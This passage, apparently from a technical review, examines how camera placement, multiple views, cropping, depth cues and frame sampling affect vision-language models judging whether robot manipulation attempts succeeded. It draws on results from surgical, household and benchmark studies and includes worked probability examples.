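Depth cameras allow a fifth method, 3D reconstruction. Each camera measures a cloud of points on the surfaces it can see, and software places all the points in one coordinate system. *MobileH2R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the clouds from a robot's head and wrist cameras. It relied mainly on the head camera at a distance, and the wrist camera filled in what the arm hid at close range.

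Reconstruction requires accurate camera positions and directions. If the software has one camera's direction wrong by 1°, points 1 m away shift by 17 mm, enough to make a standing cup appear to float. The images must also show the same moment. At 30 frames per second, an object moving at half a metre per second travels 17 mm between frames. For *RoboTacDex*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) synchronised the four cameras on and around a humanoid robot because mismatched images can make one physical state look like two. Surfaces that no camera can see remain missing from the reconstruction.

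### Requiring both views to agree

Suppose a judge assesses two views separately. From either view, it recognises 95% of successes and mistakes 40% of failures for successes, like judge A in the worked example. Software reports a success only if both verdicts are "success".

If the errors are independent, the probability of accepting a failure is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, and the probability of accepting a real success is 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. False successes fall by more than half, while recognised successes fall by five percentage points. The table compares this rule with others for 100 attempts, 20 of them successful.

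| Rule, with independent errors | Failures passed | Successes recognised | Balanced accuracy | Real share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 40% | 95% | 0.775 | 37% |
| Either of two views | 64% | 99.8% | 0.679 | 28% |
| Both of two views | 16% | 90% | 0.871 | 59% |
| Majority of three views | 35% | 99% | 0.820 | 41% |
| All of three views | 6% | 86% | 0.897 | 77% |

A majority vote of three views does worse than requiring two views to agree on success, because this judge leans towards "success". It often misjudges two of the three views when the robot has failed, but rarely when the robot has succeeded. For a judge that leans towards "failure", requiring agreement on success would make the bias worse.

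Errors from different cameras are often not independent, though. Suppose that in 30% of failures the fingers enclose the object so completely that both views look like a success. The judge passes all of these from either camera. It also passes one in seven of the remaining failures, independently for each view, which brings the total for one view to the same 40%. Requiring agreement now gives

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)² = 0.314

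A second view reduces false successes only from 40% to 31%. If errors on real successes are independent between views, balanced accuracy rises from 0.775 to 0.794, compared with 0.871 if errors on failures were independent too. A third view of the same kind lowers it to 0.778, because the judge rejects more real successes and still accepts the enclosed failures. With ten views, it would be 0.65.

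More generally, let *b* be the share of failures that the judge passes from each view, and let *ρ* be the correlation between its two verdicts on failures, from 0 for independent verdicts to 1 for identical ones. The share that passes both views is

*b*² + *ρb*(1 − *b*)

With *b* = 0.40, this is 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*. In the example with the enclosed fingers, *ρ* is about 0.64. If *ρ* were above about 0.80, requiring agreement would lower balanced accuracy, because the share of successes lost would be larger than the share of additional failures rejected.

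Two cameras can also produce errors on the same attempt less often than they would if their errors were independent. If a failure looks like a success from the front only when the cup is held in front of the shelf, and from the side only when the cup is beyond the shelf's left end, no failure looks like a success from both views. A second camera is most useful when it is placed to show the failures that the first is likely to miss, so placement matters more than the number of cameras.

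### One view or several for a VLM judge

Pacaud and colleagues tested how the number of views affects Guardian, their VLM for detecting failures. They also compared supplying the images separately with joining them into one picture. The table shows average accuracy in judging whether the robot had completed a step.

| | Joined into one picture | Separate images |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 69% | 72% |
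| Several views | 74% | 83% |

Adding camera views raised accuracy by 5 points when the images were joined into one picture and by 11 points when they were kept separate. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to visual clutter in the joined picture. Separate images also keep more fine detail.

These averages cover all the test sets, including two with only one camera, so the gain may have been larger where several views were available. They do not show whether the extra views helped with hidden contact, depth or something else. Guardian also checked written plans, always with only the front view. Its accuracy on them still differed by two points between the settings, so a difference of that size can arise without extra views.

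Obvious mistakes can still occur with three cameras. Pacaud and colleagues used three external cameras to record the attempts in UR5-Fail, and in one example Guardian judged that the robot had grasped a plate when the robot had missed it.

Google DeepMind presented better use of several cameras as an advance in a model it released in April 2026. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, give the example of deciding from several video feeds when a robot has put a blue pen into a black pen holder. In the company's own tests of success detection, the model outperformed its predecessor, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and Gemini 3.0 Flash. But the single-view and multi-view tests contain different examples, and Graesser and Xu warn that the two sets of results are not comparable, so the tests do not measure how much the second camera contributed. Measuring that would require running the model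 on the same pen attempts with one of the feeds removed.

### Two cameras on a surgical robot

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest difference between camera positions. The researchers used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research, with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The four tasks were picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt on the real robot.

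The system raises an alarm during an attempt instead of giving a verdict at the end. For each camera, a model learned from successful demonstrations how the image normally changes over a few frames, given the robot's commands. An unusual change triggers the alarm. The researchers used 19 successful attempts to set the alarm threshold for each task, then tested the system on 320 failures and 80 other successes.

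| Evidence used | Failures detected | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Alarm from either camera | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| Alarms from both cameras | 45.6% | 0.0% |
| One model trained on both views | 73.1% | 1.2% |

A cautious threshold does not fully explain the fixed camera's low score. When Huang and colleagues adjusted the thresholds afterwards to allow up to 5% false alarms on each task, the fixed camera still detected only 48.8% of failures, against 96.9% for the wrist camera. They attribute the difference to the wrist camera's closer view of the instrument tip, where many of the failures happen. In the ring task, for instance, the system detected all 20 insecure grasps from the wrist view and none from the fixed view.

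The wrist camera was not always better. In the tissue task, the fixed view revealed all 40 failures and the wrist view 39.

Reporting a failure when either camera detects one means accepting a success only when both views agree. This rule improved very little on the wrist camera alone. The fixed view caught two of the 14 failures that the wrist view missed, whereas it would have caught six or seven if its detections had been independent of the wrist camera's misses. Ten of the 14 were insecure needle grasps, dropped rings or rings out of line with the post, and the fixed view detected none of the 60 failures of those kinds. A single model trained on both views did much worse than the wrist view alone, so learned fusion can fail to use good evidence from one camera.

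Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, on each camera's video without training it on the tasks. It detected 20.3% of failures from the fixed view and 17.8% from the wrist view, and wrongly flagged 12.5% and 16.2% of successes, respectively. Its balanced accuracy was therefore close to guessing from both views (about 0.54 and 0.51), whereas a better camera position had greatly improved the trained alarm.

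Detecting unusual images is also different from judging whether a task succeeded. The failures included 40 attempts with simulated blood over both cameras' images, and the system detected all of them from either view. The blood itself looked abnormal, so the system could detect these failures without any evidence of where the needle or ring ended up. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures. Of the 90 that occurred naturally, the system detected 87.8% from the wrist camera and 20.0% from the fixed camera.

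### Grapes in the gripper, grapes on the table

Extra views help only if the judge combines them. Navasardyan and colleagues describe an attempt from UR5-Fail in which a robot was supposed to put food in a box, but its gripper never closed. In the first camera's view, a bunch of grapes appears to be between the gripper's jaws, while the second and third cameras show the grapes still on the table. Gemma-4-31B, one of the two best judges in FailBench, received all three views, but its reasoning described the grapes as inside the jaws, and it answered "success".

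Some of the three pictures are stronger evidence than others. In the first view, the grapes are on the same line of sight as the jaws, so they may be in the gripper or behind it. A clear view of the grapes lying on the table rules out a grasp, even if they appear to be held in every other view.

If Gemma had judged each picture separately and read it correctly, both a majority vote and a rule requiring full agreement would have correctly returned "failure". With two cameras in line with the jaws and only one to the side, however, the majority would have been wrong. A judge could avoid this by answering "can't tell" for any view that fits both outcomes, so that only conclusive views count. That requires the judge to recognise an ambiguous picture, which Gemma did not do in this case. Navasardyan and colleagues found the example while inspecting errors by hand, so it does not show how often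 judges ignore a conflicting view.

### Cropping the same view

In many recordings, the evidence of success or failure fills only a small part of the picture. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore tested whether Gemini 3 Flash would judge better if it saw less of the scene. First, Gemini received four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a box around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. Software cropped the fixed cameras' images to that box and left the wrist cameras' images whole. Gemini then judged the attempt with the same prompt and number of frames as before.

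Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and spoiled 160 that had been right.

| Source | Full images | Cropped | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
| RoboArena | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
| Robometer | 0.850 | 0.900 | 11 | 5 |
| RH20T | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| UR5-Fail | 0.828 | 0.857 | 8 | 4 |
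| BotFails | 0.667 | 0.694 | 13 | 9 |
| REASSEMBLE (assembly) | 0.567 | 0.591 | 12 | 9 |
| ArmNetBench | 0.723 | 0.743 | 29 | 23 |
| RoboReward | 0.840 | 0.860 | 4 | 2 |
| RoboFAC (staged mistakes) | 0.933 | 0.950 | 2 | 1 |
| Robometer (simulated) | 0.857 | 0.837 | 25 | 31 |
| BridgeData V2 failures | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL (moving items between bins) | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |

Half of cropping's net gain of 63 correct verdicts came from SimplerEnv. Across all thirteen sources, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0015). Without SimplerEnv, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.08). The benefit for real recordings is therefore less certain than the overall benefit.

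The gain from cropping seems to come more from removing distractions than from making the object bigger. With Gemma as the judge and Gemini drawing the boxes, the average was 0.768 for full images and 0.787 for cropped ones. Blacking out everything outside the box, without enlarging anything, gave 0.784, while enlarging the crop to the original image size gave only 0.774.

The results also depended on the choice of box and judge. On SimplerEnv, the boxes that raised Gemini's score by 11 points did not change Gemma's. Gemma's score on UR5-Fail fell from 0.842 to 0.727 when it drew its own boxes, perhaps because some of them cut out relevant evidence.

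Zooming in can help with small details that are visible. Graesser and Xu report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 read instruments such as pressure gauges correctly in 86% of cases, and in 93% when it could zoom in and run code to measure the image. They turned this feature off for the success-detection tests. Cropping cannot, however, separate two objects on the same line of sight or reveal a contact hidden behind the robot's fingers. Gemini's score on assembly stayed below 0.60 even with cropping, and Navasardyan and colleagues think contact is the main difficulty in that task.

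### Evidence from robot policies

Studies of policies provide indirect evidence about which camera views work for judging success. A policy uses images to choose its next movement and can correct itself as the scene changes, while a judge has to determine whether the final state meets the instruction. For example, a view that is good enough for steering a hand towards a pear may not show whether the pear ended up in the basket.

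For RoboTacDex, Wang and colleagues trained three policies with images from the humanoid's head camera, then tried adding wrist cameras or an external camera. They tested the policies on two tasks, putting a pear in a basket and putting a book in a bag. None of the policies improved significantly. The researchers suggest that two of them simply joined the images and had no way of matching points between views. The third had already succeeded with the pear in nine of ten trials using the head camera alone. With ten trials per task, even an increase from four successes to seven could easily be due to chance, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful gain.

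For MobileH2R, Wang and colleagues changed what the cameras saw during demonstrations instead of adding cameras. The robot learned in simulation to take objects from people. Their planner avoided movements that would make the object's position and orientation hard for a neural network to estimate from the images. Without this preference, the trained policy's success rate fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points. The success rate fell further under a simpler rule that kept the camera pointed at the object, because the robot often stalled while trying to line up its view.

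## Tests of depth and spatial relations

Even with a good camera view, a judge can pass a failed placement because it misreads where the object is. Researchers can test spatial perception separately by asking a VLM, for example, which surface supports a cup or which of two objects is nearer.

### Four distinctions that decide a placement

| Success | Failure that looks similar | What separates them |
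|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf | Cup held just above the shelf | Whether the shelf carries the cup's weight |
| Block in the box | Block in front of the box | Distance from the camera, or a box wall covering part of the block |
| Finger touching a bell | Finger stopping 2 mm short | Contact |
| Lid seated on a jar | Lid resting at an angle on the rim | Height of the lid all the way round |

A judge that confuses "on" with "above" passes a cup that will fall when the robot's fingers open. One that confuses "in" with "in front of" passes a block that is still on the table, and one that mistakes a near miss for contact passes an attempt that did not ring the bell. A tilted lid may be the hardest of these errors to see. If one edge of an 8 cm lid sits 3 mm too high, the lid tilts by only about 2°, and from 1 m away that edge appears less than two pixels out of place.

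*Support2Sim* (2026) uses a VLM to help rebuild photographed scenes in a simulator. Its instructions define an object as resting on another if the other carries some of its weight, and as leaning against it if the other braces it from the side. The VLM must not treat closeness or overlapping outlines as proof of contact, and it must mark each relation as visible, inferred or unclear. Simulators often use distances to judge spatial relations instead. In *GeoMind* (2026), a cube counts as inside a box if the box contains it stably for one second and its centre is within 6 cm of the target.

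Some questions about support don't test whether a model can tell an object resting on a surface from one held in the air. One sample question in *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) is which surface directly supports a cleaning rag, and the options are a sink, a shoulder, a tabletop and a floor. Since "held in the air" is not an option, a model can answer correctly by picking the nearest surface.

### The toy above the towel

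Lee and colleagues describe a model failing to tell "on" from "above". A robot had to pick up a brown toy monkey and move it on top of a yellow towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5 and described the video as ending with the gripper lowering the monkey and placing it on the towel. The video does not clearly show this. Lee and colleagues call the monkey "obviously hovering" in a caption, but in their discussion they call the final frame ambiguous.

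If the fingers are still closed around the toy, the robot has not released it, though the toy may already be touching the towel. A strip of background visible between the toy and the towel rules out contact at that point, while a dent in the towel suggests contact. From above, however, the toy hides its own underside, so the lack of a visible gap is only weak evidence of contact.

A shadow can help show whether a toy is resting on a towel or is above it. If a lamp shines from 30° off the vertical, a toy 5 cm above the towel casts a shadow about 3 cm to the side, whereas the shadow of a resting toy starts at the toy's base. Diffuse light can make this cue too faint to use.

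Lee and colleagues checked their benchmark using scoring rules under which failing to release an object can be a minor shortfall, but getting the main spatial relation wrong is a major one. A toy that rests on the towel while still in the robot's grip could therefore score a 4, while a toy hovering above the towel could score at most a 3.

Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a later model in the same line, is better at detecting success and answering spatial questions. Those overall results do not show whether it would recognise a hovering toy.

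### Questions about several synchronised views

*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MV-RoboBench, a set of 1,708 human-written questions about real robot recordings. Each question has five options, and most include simultaneous images from several cameras. Some recordings have views from a head camera and a camera on each of two grippers, and others have four views.

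Four of the eight question types test spatial understanding. The model has to find the same object in different views, choose the object nearest to or farthest from a gripper, match a head-camera image to the gripper view from the same moment, or place objects in a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 cells. The other four ask for the best plan, next movement, path or grasp.

| | All questions | Nearest or farthest object | Same object across views | Grid positions | Best plan |
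|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.4% | 55.2% | 29.0% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 56.2% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 65.2% |
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 48.3% | 21.5% | 65.7% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.9% | 43.3% | 26.0% | 6.4% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.3% | 34.8% | 20.5% | 4.9% | 28.4% |
| People | 91.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 86.3% |
| Random choice | 19.7% | 19.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% | 19.4% |

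The human figures come from five people with a background in computer science, who had no time limit. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. GPT-4.1 and Qwen scored far below chance on grid positions, which suggests that something about the wrong options made the models more likely to select them.

Feng and colleagues also tested the models on four of the question types with only one external or head-camera view. GPT-5's accuracy in identifying the nearest or farthest object was 36.3% with one view and 55.2% with all views. Its accuracy on the other three types rose by only two to four points. Extra views helped most when the answer depended on depth, but only stronger models benefited. GPT-4.1 gained 10 points on the distance questions, while the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 20.4%, close to guessing.

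Feng and colleagues read a sample of GPT-5's errors and found that it often chose the object that looked larger or closer in one picture, even when another view contradicted this. Gemma made the same kind of mistake with the grapes in FailBench. GPT-5's score on grid positions also fell from 82% to 26% when the researchers turned the external and head-camera images upside down. Software can easily correct for an inverted camera, so this weakness matters less in practice.

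Models that did well on the spatial questions also tended to do well on the robot questions, with a correlation of about 0.90 between the published averages for the two groups across the 30 models. Without the seven models that Feng and colleagues class as proprietary reasoning models, the correlation falls to about 0.6. General reasoning ability may explain much of the link. The robot questions were multiple-choice, so no robot acted on the answers, and none of the eight types was about whether an attempt succeeded.

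In an experiment closer to a judge's task, Feng and colleagues removed the correct option from seven of the question types and added "None of the above". GPT-5's accuracy fell from 57% to 13%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored below 1%. A judge faces a similar choice when a toy hovers over a towel, since "success" is nearly right but wrong. However, the prompt told the models to choose the most consistent answer if several seemed plausible, which may have made them less likely to reject all the options.

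### Distance, containment and contact

In *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on estimating distances in centimetres instead of ranking objects by distance. They photographed 151 tabletop scenes and gave each VLM one colour image and a list of possible object names. The model had to name the objects, draw a box around each and estimate its distance from the camera. The researchers used printed markers in a second photograph to determine the correct positions.

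| Model | Objects named | Median error in the image (1,920 pixels wide) | Median distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 29 pixels | 97 mm |
| GPT 5.4 | 95.9% | 17 pixels | 152 mm |
| GPT 5.4-Mini | 90.0% | 20 pixels | 139 mm |
| Qwen 3.6 | 92.4% | 241 pixels | 192 mm |

A distance error of 10 to 15 cm is larger than the width of most cups. But a judge needs to know the gap between the cup and the shelf, and if a model overestimates the distance to each by 10 cm, the errors cancel. Saccon and colleagues' figures do not show how often this happens.

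*Metric-Bench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can infer measurements of an indoor scene from a single image and a few known measurements. The models estimated depth better than width or height, but were markedly weak at estimating distances between objects.

In *EmbodimentSemantic*, Jaber, S N and colleagues (2026) tested how well VLMs identify the relations "on top of", "inside" and "in front of" in simulated scenes of a robot putting a bowl on a plate. The VLMs listed the relations between objects from an external or a wrist view, and software compared their answers with labels derived from the simulator state. The models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, often produced plausible relations but had trouble with those that depend on depth or viewpoint.

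These labels are less suitable for testing contact. The rule for "on top of" and "inside" relies partly on whether the objects' boxes overlap in the image, so a bowl held above a plate may count as on top of it. The images are also only 128 pixels wide, so with a 90° field of view, a 2 mm gap seen from 1 m would span about an eighth of a pixel.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests contact detection directly, using simulated clips of a robot moving among people and furniture. The models most often missed contact between the robot and its surroundings. The paper attributes the errors mainly to difficulty relating the images to the shape of the robot's body. Because these collisions involve the whole robot, the results may not apply to a cup touching a shelf.

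A model may answer a contact question wrongly because the contact is not visible, rather than because it reasons poorly about space. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates questions that images can answer from questions about hidden properties, such as how full an opaque bottle is. The researchers recorded people's hands with a head-mounted camera and touch sensors. On a separate set of everyday recordings, a VLM trained for the task answered 67.1% of contact questions correctly without touch data and 75.5% with touch readings added as text.

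### Depth images and depth training

A simple remedy is to give the VLM a depth map, an image whose colours show the distance to each point. Feng and colleagues added these maps to the MV-RoboBench questions. GPT-4.1's average over the eight question types rose from 29.9% to 33.1%, and its accuracy on questions about the nearest or farthest object rose from 43.3% to 45.0%. Two smaller models' scores changed by less than half a percentage point.

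The gains may have been small because another neural network had estimated the depth maps from the same colour images. By the data processing inequality, such maps cannot add information about the scene beyond what the images contain, although they can make that information easier to use. Software also rescaled and smoothed the maps, so they showed which object was nearer but not the distance in millimetres. Views generated from the existing images lowered GPT-4.1's average by almost two points.

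A depth camera adds new evidence, but the VLM still has to interpret it, and depth alone did not solve the problem in the collision tests.

Training can improve depth estimates. In *EgoDepth-Bench*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained MapAnything on images of people handling objects. MapAnything is a network that estimates depth but does not answer questions. In unfamiliar surroundings, its average error fell from 70.8% of the true distance to 9.1%. At half a metre, a 9.1% error is about 4.5 cm, which is too large to tell whether a cup is touching a shelf. *Metric-Bench* reports that VLMs also improved substantially when training rewarded correct measurements, and surpassed large proprietary models.

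### Pointing and geometric tests

A VLM can also mark the cup and the shelf in the image before it answers. This may keep it from judging the wrong object, but a point in an image gives only the object's direction from the camera, not its distance. In Saccon and colleagues' test, GPT 5.4 had a median error of 17 pixels in locating objects and 15 cm in estimating their distance.

ERQA, a set of questions about robot scenes, scores pointing as a separate skill. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered 82% of the pointing questions but only 33% of the questions that required several views. ERQA does not measure whether pointing first improves the answers to other questions.

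Saccon and colleagues use one model to outline each object, a VLM to name it and a depth camera to measure its distance, taking the median over the outlined area. They report that this gives substantially better depth estimates than asking the VLM directly. But one median distance per object does not show whether the object's base touches anything.

*Beyond Placement and Articulation* (2026) describes a geometric test of whether a surface supports an object. A vision-language model first decides what kind of surface should support the object. Software then checks that the object is within 1 cm of that surface and that its centre lies above the area enclosed by the contact points. The second condition rejects a cup standing so far over a shelf's edge that it would tip.

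The paper applies this test to computer-generated scenes, where software has the exact position of every surface. On a real robot, the underside of an object is often hidden from the camera, so software would have to infer its position from the object's shape. A toy held 5 mm above a towel would also pass the 1 cm limit, so the judge would need to check separately that the gripper had let go.

### From a correct answer to a correct verdict

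A model can answer a spatial question correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect the answer, much as Gemma's verdicts in FailBench sometimes didn't reflect doubts raised in its reasoning. Jaber and colleagues found something similar with robot policies, where adding a written list of spatial relations to the instructions improved performance on several tasks but worsened it on others.

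Conversely, a model can give a reasonable answer without using the picture. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) tests for this by asking VLMs for the distance between two marked regions. It compares the VLMs with a method based only on estimated depth and checks whether the VLMs' answers cluster on a few numbers.

Researchers would have to ask a judge for both the spatial relation and the verdict on the same attempts to find out whether it uses its spatial answers. Suppose a model sees 100 failures in which the robot holds a toy above a towel. It correctly answers "not touching" in 80 cases but marks 50 of the 100 attempts as successes. At least 30 of those verdicts contradict its correct spatial answer, and a better depth estimate would not prevent them.

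Software could enforce consistency by returning "failure" whenever the model answers "not touching". In this example, that would reduce the false successes from 50 to at most 20. The rule also needs a way to handle contact hidden from the camera. *Seeing is Believing* (2025), which uses a VLM to help a robot plan with incomplete information, allows separate questions about whether a relation is known to be true and whether it is known to be false. The VLM must answer "no" if the answer is unknown, so two "no" answers mark the relation as unknown.

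## Comparisons of the final frame with the full video

The final frame of a video may be enough to confirm that a cup is on a shelf, but it cannot show whether the robot's arm hit a vase on the way there. Researchers have given judges inputs ranging from the final frame alone to the full video, and a few have compared these inputs on the same tasks.

### What each input can reveal

With only the final frame, a judge has to infer what happened from the result. Adding a start frame lets the judge compare the result with the original scene. Sampled frames, such as RoboJev's ten, show parts of the movement. The full video contains everything the camera recorded, but a model that accepts video may sample frames from it internally.

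Suppose two identical cups of coffee stand on a table, and the instruction is to put the left one on the upper shelf. If the camera has a clear view, the four inputs can reveal these failures:

| What goes wrong | Final frame | Start and end frames | Sampled frames | Whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup ends up on the lower shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot takes the right cup | No, the cups look the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
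| The robot spills coffee and wipes it up | No | Only if the cup is visibly less full | If a frame shows the puddle | Yes |
| The robot lifts the right cup, puts it back, then moves the left one | No | Only if the right cup has shifted | If a frame shows it in the air | Yes |
| The arm hits a vase, which stays upright | No | Only if the vase has shifted | Rarely, if the contact is brief | Yes |

Sampled frames are more likely to show evidence that lasts longer. By the earlier sampling calculation, ten frames from a one-minute attempt have a 90% chance of showing a cup that is in the air for six seconds, but only a 15% chance of showing a one-second knock.

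### When the end state is enough

The task determines whether the last three rows of the table count as failures. If the instruction only requires the left cup to be on the upper shelf, success depends only on the final state, *s*ₜ. Success at "Move the block 10 cm to the left" also depends on the first state, so the judge needs the block's starting position. Success at "Carry the soup without spilling any" depends on every state in between as well.

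Earlier frames can supply evidence that the final frame lacks, even when success depends only on the end state. If a robot drops a ball into an opaque box and closes the lid, only the earlier frames show the ball going in. When success depends on how the robot did the task, even perfect knowledge of the final state is not enough to judge it.

Instructions often don't say whether a robot that makes a mistake and then corrects it has succeeded. If a robot drops an apple, picks it up again and puts it in the bowl, Chen would count the attempt as a success. Navasardyan and colleagues use a different rule for BotFails, a collection of kitchen tasks in which a person steers a low-cost arm and makes deliberate mistakes. Their rule would count the same attempt as a failure if the annotator had marked the drop as abnormal. A judge cannot reliably apply the intended definition unless its prompt states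 which one that is.

The choice of failures also limits what a test can show about timing. One FailBench source, made from BridgeData V2 recordings, has only a start frame and an end frame. Half of the failures that Navasardyan and colleagues took from it involve the wrong object, and half leave an object in the wrong state or place. Two frames can show both kinds of failure, so a high score on this source is no evidence that a judge can detect a collision or a spill.

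### One frame against ten

Chen tested RoboJev on the 459 attempts from unfamiliar labs, using either the final frame or ten frames as input. Its AUROC was 0.776 with the final frame and 0.890 with ten frames. A randomly chosen failure therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen success in about 22% of pairs with the final frame and 11% with ten frames.

Since Chen defines success by what the robot has achieved at the end, this gain probably does not come mainly from catching spills and collisions. The earlier frames may show where objects started, which of them moved, or what the gripper was holding before it blocked the view. Chen did not separate these explanations. RoboJev's training also favoured ten-frame inputs where available, so some of the gain may come from training on that format.

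Chen's other results suggest that going from four frames to ten matters much less. The base model had these AUROC scores:

| Base model's test set | Four frames | Ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar labs | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Familiar robot | 0.983 | 0.979 |

The prompt's wording changed along with the number of frames, so neither difference in score shows the effect of the extra frames alone. On the familiar robot, the ten-frame input also included the last image from two additional cameras, but the score did not rise. The four-frame score was already close to 1, which left little room for improvement.

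### When more frames may not help

More images make the input longer, and some models perform poorly on long inputs. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), which uses a VLM's judgments as training rewards, also tested Generative Value Learning, a method that gives a VLM a demonstration video as well as the video of the attempt. The researchers ran this method with a 32-billion-parameter model because smaller models performed poorly with the longer context.

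A longer input may also make a brief event harder to notice. A one-second knock takes up a sixtieth of a one-minute video at any frame rate. Adding frames makes the input more likely to contain the knock, but the model still has to find it among many frames where nothing important happens. If the model can only process a limited amount of image data, adding frames may reduce the detail in each one.

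Some systems use only part of the video. *SARM* (2025) estimates a robot's progress in folding a T-shirt from eight observations taken 30 frames apart, which cover seven seconds at 30 frames per second. Its developers chose this setting after testing alternatives.

Which frame a VLM sees can matter as much as how many it sees. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a training method in which software selects a key observation from each attempt and asks a VLM whether it shows success. In four simulated tasks, the robot learned less well when the VLM always received the final observation instead. The paper concludes that the final frame is not always the most informative.

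That experiment compared how well policies learned, which is only an indirect measure of how accurately the VLM judged. Selecting a frame to judge also carries the same risk as Du and colleagues' household rule, because software that picked the frame most like success could mark the task as successful even if the cup later fell off the shelf.

A judge can also pass an attempt before the robot has finished. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports this problem in a simulated task where a robot moves a can. On examples from expert demonstrations, the VLM recognised every completed task but also passed 26.1% of cases where the can was not yet in place. The researchers then had language models repeatedly rewrite the instruction, adding details such as visible conditions for success. With the best version, the VLM passed none of the unfinished cases but recognised only 68.8% of the completed ones.

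Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.84, but policies trained with the rewritten instruction performed better. This fits the earlier evidence that false successes harm learning more than false failures do. The 0.84 may be too high, because the researchers measured it on the same demonstrations they had used to choose the wording.

### The apple that never reached the bowl

A judge given the full video may not use all of it. For example, in the attempt mentioned earlier, a robot dropped an apple after about 63 seconds, but Gemma-4-31B's reasoning still described the apple as being in the bowl. The video comes from REFLECT, the FailBench source with 30 scripted kitchen failures.

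Occlusion and missing frames cannot explain this error. The bowl is empty in every frame after the drop, so the final frame alone was enough to rule out success.

The earlier frames may have made success seem likely. Most of the video shows a robot handling an apple in a scene with a bowl, and a model may infer success from that without checking the ending. Navasardyan and colleagues suspect something similar in other recordings, where the judge seems to have scored the approach instead of the outcome. In one, the judge counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. If this explanation is right, a longer video could make some false successes more likely.

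Researchers could look for the source of Gemma's error by giving it only the last frame of the apple video. If its answer changed to "failure", the earlier frames had caused the error. If it still described an apple in the bowl, the cause would be either how it reads a single image or the expectation that the instruction creates. They could also replace the ending with one in which the apple lands in the bowl. If Gemma gave the same reasons for both endings, it would not be basing its verdict on the ending.

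Navasardyan and colleagues' cropping experiment gives a little evidence about the source of the difficulty. When Gemini 3 Flash cropped the images to the region that would show whether the task had succeeded, Gemma recognised 24 of the 30 REFLECT failures instead of 19. With the same crops, Gemini recognised 15 instead of 17. Cropping may have helped Gemma notice details such as an empty bowl, but all 30 attempts were failures, so a general shift towards answering "failure" would have produced the same gain.

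### Finding the moment of failure

If a judge's output includes the time the apple fell, people can check it quickly, and a robot could use it to decide which step to repeat. Testing whether a judge gets the time right requires labels for moments within an attempt.

The frame labels in BotFails are the most detailed type. Researchers can compare them with a detector's output frame by frame and report the share of abnormal frames it flagged and the share of normal frames it wrongly flagged. Overall accuracy would be misleading. In a one-minute video with ten frames per second, a three-second mistake takes up 30 of the 600 frames, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of them.

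Turning frame labels into a verdict creates another difficulty. If one flagged frame is enough to fail an attempt, even rare false alarms add up. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames, independently of one another. The probability that it flags at least one of 600 normal frames is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

It would therefore fail almost half of all flawless attempts. The figure would be lower in practice because false alarms tend to occur in runs of neighbouring frames. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would lower it further, but could miss a brief collision.

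Dividing a recording into actions takes less labelling. REASSEMBLE, the source of FailBench's assembly attempts, splits 153 long recordings into about 4,551 actions, or roughly 30 per recording, and labels each one a success or failure. These labels show which action failed but not the exact moment it failed.

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) uses localisation to train policies. A VLM marks a boundary in a failed attempt, which the training method uses to treat actions differently depending on when they happened. The input includes videos from a head camera and two wrist cameras, with up to six frames for every 25 control steps. Software visibly labels each frame with its camera and position in the attempt, so the VLM can refer to a particular moment. The VLM also receives the gripper's commanded and measured opening as text, which could help date a slip that the fingers hide from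 the cameras.

Google tests a related skill called moment-finding, in which the model must identify the exact frame where an important event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Google reports that in its own tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, was 91.3% accurate, and its answers averaged 0.96 seconds from the correct moment. Google does not explain in its announcement how close an answer must be to count as correct.

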